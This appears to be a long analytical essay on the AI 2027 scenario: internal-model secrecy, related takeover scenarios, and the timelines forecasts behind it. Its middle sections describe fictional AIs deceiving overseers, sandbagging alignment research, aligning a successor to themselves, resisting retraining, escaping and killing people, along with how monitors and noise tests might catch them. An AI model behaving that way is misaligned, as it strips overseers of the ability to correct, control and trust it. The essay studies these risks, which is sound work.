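External evaluators receive Agent-3-mini a week before its public release. One of them retrains it on published biological weapons data and finds it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs through the design of a weapon. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, but keeps the weights on its own servers, and the model is very resistant to prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. These precautions are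 sensible, but OpenBrain could have considered similar ones for Agent-2. OpenBrain's lead over competitors explains why it withheld Agent-2 and released Agent-3-mini better than the level of danger does.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain also misuses a warning from AI safety researchers, who feared that internal use of AI would speed up research until people could no longer follow it or make it safe. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason not to inform the public. Because the models are best at AI research, the public's understanding falls further behind as that research accelerates.

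### The 250 people who know

Only a small group, which the text calls an "elite silo", knows the full abilities of Agent-2. Kokotajlo and Lifland put 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 US officials in it. Of the staff, 140 work on making models more capable and 25 on security, monitoring and control. Another 15 test for dangerous abilities and manage the company's safety commitments. Ten work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and ten are executives. Of the officials, 15 are from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the US AI Safety Institute.

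This list contains nobody from Congress, the courts or an allied government, so the secrecy in the story excludes several institutions that could restrain OpenBrain. It doesn't keep out OpenBrain's main adversary, China, whose spies have already infiltrated the company. Some of them are coerced because they have families in China.

OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February because the President and his agencies are practically the only people who could stop it. The company also expects favours from the White House, which can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President settles for stricter security requirements in its defence contract.

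These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. Using an insider's credentials, China takes about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers, so that no single transfer stands out, and finishes in less than two hours. An Agent-1 monitor detects an anomalous transfer, but China still gets a working copy of a model that most of the US government has never seen.

In May, America's allies know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AISI, a government institute that tests advanced AI, before deployment, but it "defined deployment to only include external deployment, so London remains in the dark". According to a footnote, the EU is "similarly behind the curve" because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

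OpenBrain's agreement with the UK takes effect only before a release, and the company has no near-term plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3. It can therefore use both models for months without telling the institute anything, and without breaking its promise. Better testing by the institute could not fix this, because the weakness is in what triggers the agreement. AI 2027 covers the loophole very briefly and does not explain why British officials accepted the definition, or which European rules, if any, it refers to.

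Some US officials see keeping the models unreleased as an advantage because it postpones job losses. In August the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the UK, useful information and limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. Agent-4 arrives in September. When the allies learn about it in October, they realise that the United States had placated them with glimpses of obsolete models.

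The secret has to last only nine months, from January to October. AI 2027 says AI could plausibly improve up to five times more slowly in 2027 than it does in the scenario. If everything else slowed down equally, 250 people would have to keep the secret for almost four years, with many more chances for a leak, an inquiry or a competitor's release. OpenBrain's secrecy therefore succeeds partly because the takeoff is fast.

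### How the research itself goes wrong

OpenBrain describes how its models should behave in a document called the Spec and trains them to follow it. Its researchers cannot inspect a model to find out whether the training worked, so they can only watch what the model does and infer why.

Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part is meant to make it honest. Evaluators can tell true answers from false ones on well-defined machine-learning problems, but on questions they cannot check, a convincing false answer earns as much reward as an honest one. AI 2027 tentatively describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, apart from some flattery. Agent-3 tries to look good to OpenBrain instead of doing what is good, but does not plot against the company. Agent-4 knowingly works against OpenBrain. The scenario summarizes its drives as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge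 and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

Faster research also makes supervision harder. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, even with Agent-2's help. Later, Agent-3 supervises Agent-4, which is much more capable and uses neuralese that Agent-3 cannot understand. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if OpenBrain used 1% of its computing power to run a monitor that needed a tenth as much as Agent-4, the monitor could check about a tenth of Agent-4's computation. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at making models more capable, because OpenBrain trained it on plenty of capability work and hardly any alignment work.

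By September, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity and much of its daily operation. It also expects Agent-4 to design a successor, Agent-5, and align it to the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself instead. Agent-4 does not need to escape from the data centre, because its ordinary work gives it control over the next model.

Agent-4 can do most of this work openly because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, research into aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 is very similar to research into aligning it to the Spec. They also think Agent-4 has an easier problem than its human supervisors, since it can explore designs that contain copies of itself. Agent-4 hides its intentions by deliberately doing poor work on the small share of alignment research that might expose it. In this scenario, a safety test before Agent-5's public release would come too late, because Agent-4 would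 already have chosen Agent-5's goals and could have taught it how to pass.

AI 2027 acknowledges that much of this is speculation. It says that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story more optimistic, if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest English. It also considers it plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. Lifland recalled in an August 2026 interview with Filan (AXRP, *50*) that the authors had given the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They had tried to choose the most likely outcome only for broader matters, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned at all. A reader can therefore reject Agent-4's exact motives and still accept the warning, but anyone who expects training to instil the intended goals has no reason to accept the events that follow.

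### The memo and the vote

Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Tools that detect what a model is processing also keep flagging deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 does unrelated work. These tools raise false alarms too, and none of the evidence is conclusive. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it very plausible that a real company would fail to catch such a system.

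The alignment researchers circulate a memo inside OpenBrain. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause would give China the lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first learns of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The chief executive instead suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

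AI 2027 splits into two endings here, depending on how two members of the ten-person committee vote. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee and then of the government, partly by keeping alarming evidence from appearing. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

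In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times its previous alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model that has to reason in English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. Later models appear to be aligned, though nobody can be sure, and people keep control of them. China's AI is still misaligned, but it makes a deal with the stronger American one.

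The leak gives the committee a reason to reconsider and creates pressure to slow down, but it happens in both endings, so publicity alone does not prevent the bad one. OpenBrain's response matters more. In the good ending, it lets outside experts examine the model, and they find the evidence missed by a team of about ten alignment researchers.

### How the authors arrived at this story

Lifland wrote most of the first draft, with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision for the project and supplied much of the broad narrative. Larsen joined around mid-2024 and worked on every part of the story. Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work.

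Lifland and his co-authors worked out the misalignment plot at a whiteboard. He said on the AXRP podcast that they went through the story and asked at each point what goals the AI had and why. They had written out several hypotheses about those goals and used the one they thought most likely, but he did not think there was a very satisfying explanation for how they chose the overall progression. They had numerical forecasts for the pace of events, which helped them space out milestones such as automated coding and automated research. They had no comparable forecasts for the plot's steps from flattery to deliberate sabotage, so those steps deserve less confidence than the dates.

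The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Lifland told AXRP that they added a second ending to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers. They did not write a more robust good ending because, given the geopolitics, they could find no realistic conditions under which OpenBrain could slow down for much longer than two or three months.

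AI 2027 has a single dominant company partly because work on it started in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead and the authors assumed that one company would continue to lead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leading companies would have affected the whole plot. Lifland now thinks they could have foreseen a close race, because the companies' computing power was not going to be very concentrated.

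Under this assumption, OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 and Agent-3 private because its rivals start out three to nine months behind. Lifland thought a closer race would narrow the gap between what a company has and what the public can see, and make concentration of power less likely. But he also thought the companies would trust one another less and might race harder.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up scenario that Lifland credited to Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind at the start of 2027. It also drops an assumption that the slowdown ending depends on, that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down after discovering its misalignment. That assumption is generous, since Agent-4 by then runs the company's cybersecurity and outperforms the systems that monitor it.

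## Why the best systems stay unreleased in these accounts

OpenBrain can keep its best models to itself because its American rivals start three to nine months behind. But a company that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it. The scenarios give four main reasons why a company would accept that loss: computing power is valuable for research, a release helps competitors and thieves, the company fears government intervention, and the models themselves are dangerous.

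### What a company gains by waiting

A company can use its chips to serve customers or to do research. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use about 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Training runs and customers would get about 20% each.

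In this projection, customers would get a smaller share of the company's computing power, but still more than 20 times as much as in 2024, because the total would be about 40 times as large. Dean warned that this division depends far more on the rapid progress in AI 2027 than his estimates of chip production do, so it illustrates the motive but is not independent evidence for it.

Selling access to a model also pays for research. Suppose an hour of a chip's time costs a company $2 and customers pay $4 for it. Selling that hour lets the company buy two hours of research later, which is usually better than one hour now. But new chips take time to order and install, and a company that expects the decisive progress within six months won't want to wait that long for them. The motive to use chips for research instead of selling access is therefore strongest during an intelligence explosion and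 fairly weak before one. It also requires the value of research to rise faster than the price customers will pay, since a better model is worth more to customers too.

Competitors can learn from a release which abilities are achievable, and they can train their own models on the new model's answers. A release may also make theft easier, because a company that serves a model to millions of people has to put the weights on more servers. Withholding a model doesn't fully protect it, though. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 even though OpenBrain has never released it.

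Kokotajlo explained the fear of outsiders most fully in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He predicted that company leaders would fear a public backlash and expect competitors to race harder if they found out. Privately, the leaders might also fear being shut down. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut its funding.

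A government that supports the company may want secrecy for its own reasons. According to Axios, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would be "the United States' most important national defense project". Governments rarely publish what their most important weapons can do, so a company with a military partner could find it harder to disclose its progress.

The most respectable reason to withhold a model is that it is dangerous, and this reason becomes more persuasive as models improve. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is less dangerous if only 200 employees can use it than if a million people can. But withholding a model doesn't protect against the possibility that it might sabotage its successor, because it has access to the successor inside the company. A safety rule that applies only to releases can therefore keep a model from the public while leaving the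 company free to use it for the work in which sabotage would do the most harm.

Some delay would occur even if companies had no motive to hold a model back, because they spend time testing it, improving it and preparing to serve it. In 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. Although this is only a guess, it is enough to calculate what happens when research speeds up and the delay stays the same.

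### How much progress a delay hides

Multiplying the delay by the progress multiplier gives the amount of ordinary algorithmic progress that the public has not yet seen. The multipliers below come from the AI Futures Project's story and are for early 2026, March 2027 and September 2027.

| Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress hidden by a 3-month delay | Algorithmic progress hidden by a 9-month delay | All AI progress hidden by a 3-month delay |
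|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 3.75 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 36 months | 7.5 months |
| 50 | 150 months | 450 months | 76.5 months |

The last column also counts progress from adding chips, which AI does not speed up, so its totals are lower. These totals better measure how far the public's models have fallen behind. Even so, at a multiplier of 50, a delay of one season puts those models more than six years of progress behind.

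These figures assume a constant multiplier during the delay. In AI 2027 the multiplier is 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If it stays at 10 through July, the three months from July to September contain 85 months of algorithmic progress, or about seven years, instead of the 150 months in the table.

The numbers in the table also hold only if enough progress is left to make. If ordinary research would reach its limits after another five to ten years, a three-month delay can hide at most that much progress (60 to 120 months), whatever the multiplier. The AI Futures Project expects Agent-4 to reach such a limit soon, at least for its type of design. The largest numbers are therefore upper bounds that a real company might never reach. This limit matters much less for multipliers of 1.5 and 4, which require only a few months or years of further progress.

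The same arithmetic shows how quickly a company would have to release its models to keep the public equally well informed as the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 1.5, a three-month delay leaves the public 4.5 months of algorithmic progress behind. To keep the gap at 4.5 months with a multiplier of 4, the company would have to release each advance within 34 days. At 50, it would have less than three days, which is too short for any serious safety test. Faster releases therefore cannot solve the problem for long, and the company would have to tell outsiders about its models before releasing them or slow its research.

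### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret*, which he drafted about a year before publishing it, Kokotajlo predicts that by default the existence of AGI would remain a closely guarded secret for some months. He defines AGI strictly, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He objects to the secrecy because people could lose control of the AI, and because the few who do control it could gain too much power.

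The loss of control begins with a shortage of people. A few dozen employees would have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo lists questions this group might face, including whether the AI should obey its developers if they appear to be corrupt, and whether the company should accept a less powerful system if people can monitor its reasoning. The White House would hesitate to bring in experts because each one could leak information.

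Kokotajlo distinguishes flaws that an AI tries to hide from flaws that it does not. A model that misunderstands an instruction will usually make a visible mistake, which its developers can correct. A model with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would change those goals, and behave well until the developers trust it. Because a very capable model would have many permissions, one hidden flaw could be catastrophic even if the company had fixed a hundred ordinary ones. Kokotajlo thinks a hurried project would probably produce at least a few hidden flaws.

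He also gave probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to only 95% and include two kinds he did not define, so they deserve little weight. His argument about the size of the group doesn't depend on them, since having more people look for a hidden flaw would help whether the chance of one was 10% or 80%.

Even if the AI turns out to be trustworthy, the second harm remains. The people who control it could order it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo thinks they might also be tempted by less extreme abuses. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one. Informing the President would not remove this danger. Kokotajlo argues that even executives who wanted power for themselves would tell him, because he might close the project down if he first learned about it from a whistleblower.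 Once he has joined the project, Kokotajlo argues, he will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

He used to think that openness would make matters worse, because announcing a breakthrough would lead rivals to race harder, and the winner might be whoever cut the most corners on safety. By 2025 he had concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spies, even if the American public did not. He again cited the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

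This change of mind is well supported for China but less so for American competitors, which have no intelligence service. Even if they are already working as hard as possible, they might still gain from learning which approach succeeded. Gossip narrows the difference, because employees of rival companies go to the same parties and sometimes live together. But publishing results would probably help some competitors. Kokotajlo accepts that openness has costs but argues that company leaders and officials will tend to exaggerate them.

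He does not ask companies to publish model weights, which would give terrorists the model itself. His proposals would give outsiders information and supervised access:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret, and say publicly that doing so would be unsafe and unethical.
- Once its models reached agreed scores on certain tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems.
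- At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to every model the company still used internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, a document arguing that its systems do not endanger the public, and keep it up to date.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo expects these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The upper figure is plausible as a headcount, because OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers and he wants to admit 10,000 outsiders. The improvement in results would probably be smaller, because many of the outsiders would repeat one another's work and none would know the model as well as its developers. Even a much smaller improvement could matter if the outsiders found one flaw that the company had missed.

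In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo claims that openness would make a seizure of power less likely. A commenter doubted that it would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI has the power, and that publicity would probably just transfer that choice from the company to the President. The commenter added that asking everyone would not work either, because no existing procedure can reliably combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a good argument that disclosure alone would not produce a fair outcome, but it does not refute Kokotajlo's narrower claim, because Congress and the courts cannot oppose a seizure of power they don't know about.

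### What else could go wrong inside

Other writers describe a similar company but disagree about what goes wrong. This matters because outside scrutiny would help much more with some of these failures than others.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* in early 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenEye builds U3, a model whose reasoning people cannot read. U3 conceals its aims, gains control of the computers it runs on and spreads copies of itself outside the company. It eventually provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons. U3 takes control more directly than Agent-4 does in AI 2027, so better security would do more to stop U3 than Agent-4.

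Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the decisive failure even earlier in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, work on hard mathematics problems for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. During the run, Sable finds a way to stop later training from changing its aims. Galvanic then offers Sable to businesses, and this release increases the danger by giving it more opportunities to escape. A public report after the run would come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building such systems at all, which follows from their premises. If one run can be fatal, 10,000 outside researchers would have to examine the model before it started and know what to look for.

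In scenarios from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the AI may do exactly what its owners want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

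Keeping a model unreleased directly creates exclusive access, which a plotter could use to stage a coup. A model with a hidden loyalty to the plotter doesn't have to be withheld, and would be more useful to them if armies and ministries had bought it. Wider release would therefore reduce the first risk but could increase the second, unless outsiders could also inspect how the company had trained the model. Testing for dangerous abilities would miss most of this, because a perfectly obedient model can pass every test and still obey the wrong person.

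*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, adds a problem that can arise even if nobody is plotting. It argues that total AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort, because running costs fall about tenfold a year and available computing power grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If those trends continued, a century of technological progress could happen within a decade.

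Governments would not speed up as much as technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project then starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The paper proposes keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power, and building AI tools that help institutions make decisions. If the best models remained inside one company, the institutions that most needed those tools would have worse ones than the company they were trying to oversee.

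In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a similar amount of AI labour with much better results. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that AI 2027 borrows for OpenBrain's workforce in June 2027. The AI Futures Project calls the essay commendable and notes that Amodei, too, expects a century of technological progress in a decade. In the essay, the geniuses work mainly on problems outside AI, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty, and Amodei accepts that experiments, clinical trials and human institutions would slow them down.

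Amodei was deliberately writing about what could go right, so his essay is not a forecast that nothing will go wrong. He also says little about how the company would divide its computing power. A company that wanted cures would give its best models to biologists, and many outsiders would soon see what the models could do, whereas a company racing to build the next model would keep them for its own researchers. Since Amodei runs a company that has to make this choice, the essay would have been more informative if he had explained what would lead such a company to prioritize biology.

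### Could a company keep the secret?

Companies may be unable to withhold their best models for long because they need the revenue. In AI 2027's figures for 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing power. If it had no customers, investors would have to cover nearly all of that spending for a product they couldn't see anyone buying. Dean expected both revenue and costs to grow about threefold a year, so the company would need ever larger sales to pay for its research.

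Competition adds to this pressure. If a rival releases a model that is almost as good, customers can switch to it, and employees and investors may follow. The secrecy in AI 2027 depends on one company having a comfortable lead. In a closer race, any company that held back its best model could lose customers to a rival that released first.

These pressures force companies to release something, but not necessarily their best model. Suppose two companies each have an internal model six months ahead of the one they sell. Either can win customers by releasing a model one month better than the other's product and still keep a five-month lead internally. A company can also sell a smaller, cheaper version, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. Competition should therefore narrow the gap between internal and public models without closing it. The need for revenue is weakest when secrecy matters most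 in the scenarios, because a company with enough money and chips for the next six months can postpone sales until then.

Employees could reveal what the company doesn't release. Suppose each of the 250 people who know about Agent-2 has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it in nine months is only about 10%. This is a strong reason to doubt a long conspiracy, and AI 2027 includes a leak in October.

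AI could make such secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of people who know them. With 25 people instead of 250, the chance of nine months without a leak rises to about 80%. A company can also monitor everything its AI workers write and erase their memories, which it cannot do to people. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon contract. Both Google projects became public after employees objected to them. The leak calculations assume that people are equally likely to leak and act independently, but one determined employee would be enough to reveal the secret.

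A leaker also has to convince people. An employee's announcement that an intelligence explosion has begun may sound like an advertisement for the company's products. Internal documents or examples of the model's work would be more persuasive, but copying them could break the law and reveal the leaker's identity. Large data centres provide little confirmation because they look much the same from outside whether they serve customers or run experiments.

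Companies may also want to publicise what an unreleased model can do. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Such announcements would make secrecy less complete than Kokotajlo feared, but companies can choose what to announce and have little reason to publicise achievements that would alarm a regulator.

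### When adoption matters more than invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether a model that nobody outside the company uses could change the world so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built with them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

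On this view, even if a company's internal model suddenly became much more capable, its effect on the economy would grow gradually, because hospitals, courts and banks would still need years to decide how to use it. Society would have time to notice problems and correct them, as it has with earlier technologies.

The argument for slow adoption is persuasive about most of the economy, but it applies least well to AI research. The company that builds an automated researcher is also its first user. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to use the model, its employees already know how the model works, and it can reorganise its teams within weeks. *AI 2027* can therefore accept that hospitals adopt AI slowly and still have an intelligence explosion inside OpenBrain.

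Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that AI systems often have to learn from real use, as self-driving cars did over many years on public roads. If an automated researcher, or the more general system it is trying to build, needed this kind of experience, its developer would have to release models to improve them. Kokotajlo concedes that training would be hard to conceal if it depended on millions of interactions with customers, but he expects that it won't depend on them if AGI arrives within the next few years. Coding and mathematics are evidence for his view, because a computer can check many of the answers without customers. It is much less clear that a company could train good judgement about medicine or diplomacy this way.

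Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They worry that this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that might all fail in the same way. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving its defences against hacking. Kokotajlo shares their objection to keeping the most powerful AI in a few hands, but they disagree about how powerful it is likely to become.

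Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI 2027 team in the magazine Asterisk. The two groups agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if companies developed and deployed a sufficiently strong form of AGI in the near future. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that companies should be more transparent. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

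They disagreed about how likely such an explosion is, but a government can justify asking companies about their internal models without settling that question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, asking does little harm. If Kokotajlo is right, the government would need the answers while the multiplier was still low, because at a multiplier of 50, companies would make about four years of progress at the ordinary pace in the month it took to prepare a report.

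## The numerical forecasts behind AI 2027 and the case against them

Two supplements to *AI 2027* estimate how much time governments would have. One, the timelines model, forecasts when AI will take over the coding in AI research. The other forecasts how long the resulting feedback loop will take to reach superintelligence. The team put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the story, but critics have examined it more closely than any other part of *AI 2027*.

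### When AI takes over the coding

The timelines supplement forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. Under AI Futures Project's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland wrote the forecast with Nikola Jurkovic and several professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, using two methods.

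The simpler method extends a trend found by METR, which timed people on programming and research tasks and recorded which ones AI models could complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate rested on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

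They also had to decide how long a superhuman coder's time horizon would be. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real tasks, but raised his figure to ten years because METR's tasks and human timings are less demanding. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the public does. Elsewhere, Kokotajlo guessed a much larger gap of three to nine months.

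Lifland preferred the second method, called *benchmarks and gaps*. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score, and estimates when AI will match the best human given eight hours per task. It then adds the time needed to get from these tidy tasks to real work. Lifland's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

- 18 months to handle programming tasks that take a person about a month
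- 3 months to work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines
- 6 months to work from a vague description, without tests to check the result
- 1.4 months to manage several connected projects
- 1.7 months to learn the specialised work of an AI company
- 6.9 months to become fast and cheap enough
- 5.5 months for anything the authors had overlooked

These estimates add up to 42.5 months, compared with about 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The largest disagreement was over how long AI would take to learn to work without tests, which FutureSearch put at 18 months and Jurkovic at three. In the simulation, AI assistance then shortens the total.

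*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people misjudge which skills a job requires and find new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A respondent in the same discussion argues that earlier benchmarks differed more obviously from the real job, but accepts the warning. The objection is a good reason to prefer FutureSearch's allowance for overlooked gaps, almost 15 months, over Lifland's five and a half months.

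| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The overall judgements are later because they allow for events outside the models. FutureSearch added about a year, and *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives the reasons: governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and companies might have setbacks or prioritise other products. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. The three forecasts therefore support 2027 as a serious possibility, but none has it as the overall median.

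### Doublings that get faster

If doublings came at a steady pace, even Jurkovic's lower threshold would not be reached until the end of 2028. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work, about 250 hours, takes ten doublings, or 45 months from March 2025. The early dates in the simpler model therefore require faster growth, which comes partly from AI speeding up research and partly from assuming that the doublings get faster. Lifland gave that assumption a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%.

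In this accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r. The total time for all future doublings is

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T/r.

Infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. If T is 4 months and r is 0.1, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With the supplement's T of 4.5 months and the same r, this happens after 45 months, in December 2028.

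| Horizon required | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years of work | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

These figures leave out AI assistance and the adjustments for cost and internal models. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the date by more than two years if doublings are steady, but by eight months if they accelerate. The value of r matters far more. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, almost four years later.

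Lifland gave Filan two reasons to expect acceleration. The first is that each further increase in task length requires fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate skills, but someone who can carry out a 100-year project has already learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and needs to learn little more for a 500-year project. The second is that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at a steady rate.

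The second argument is fairly strong, but it only concerns what happens eventually, so it is compatible with an infinite horizon in 2029 or 2060. The first could in principle help estimate how fast the doubling times shrink, but Lifland had no measurement to use, and said he chose 10% in the original model because it seemed roughly reasonable. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045. Lifland thought this was unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend and how to extend it.

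### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement assumes a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. AI Futures Project then estimates how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI help or additional computing power, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median time with AI |
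|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The multiplier rises between milestones, so the calculation can't simply divide 19 years by 25. At a constant 25, those 19 years of research would take nine months, and at 250 they would take four weeks. If the multiplier instead grows by a constant percentage with each human-year of progress, from 25 to 250, the time is

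19 × (1 − 25/250) ÷ (25 × ln 10) ≈ 0.3 years,

which agrees with the simulation. The whole passage to superintelligence has a median of about a year, ending in April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

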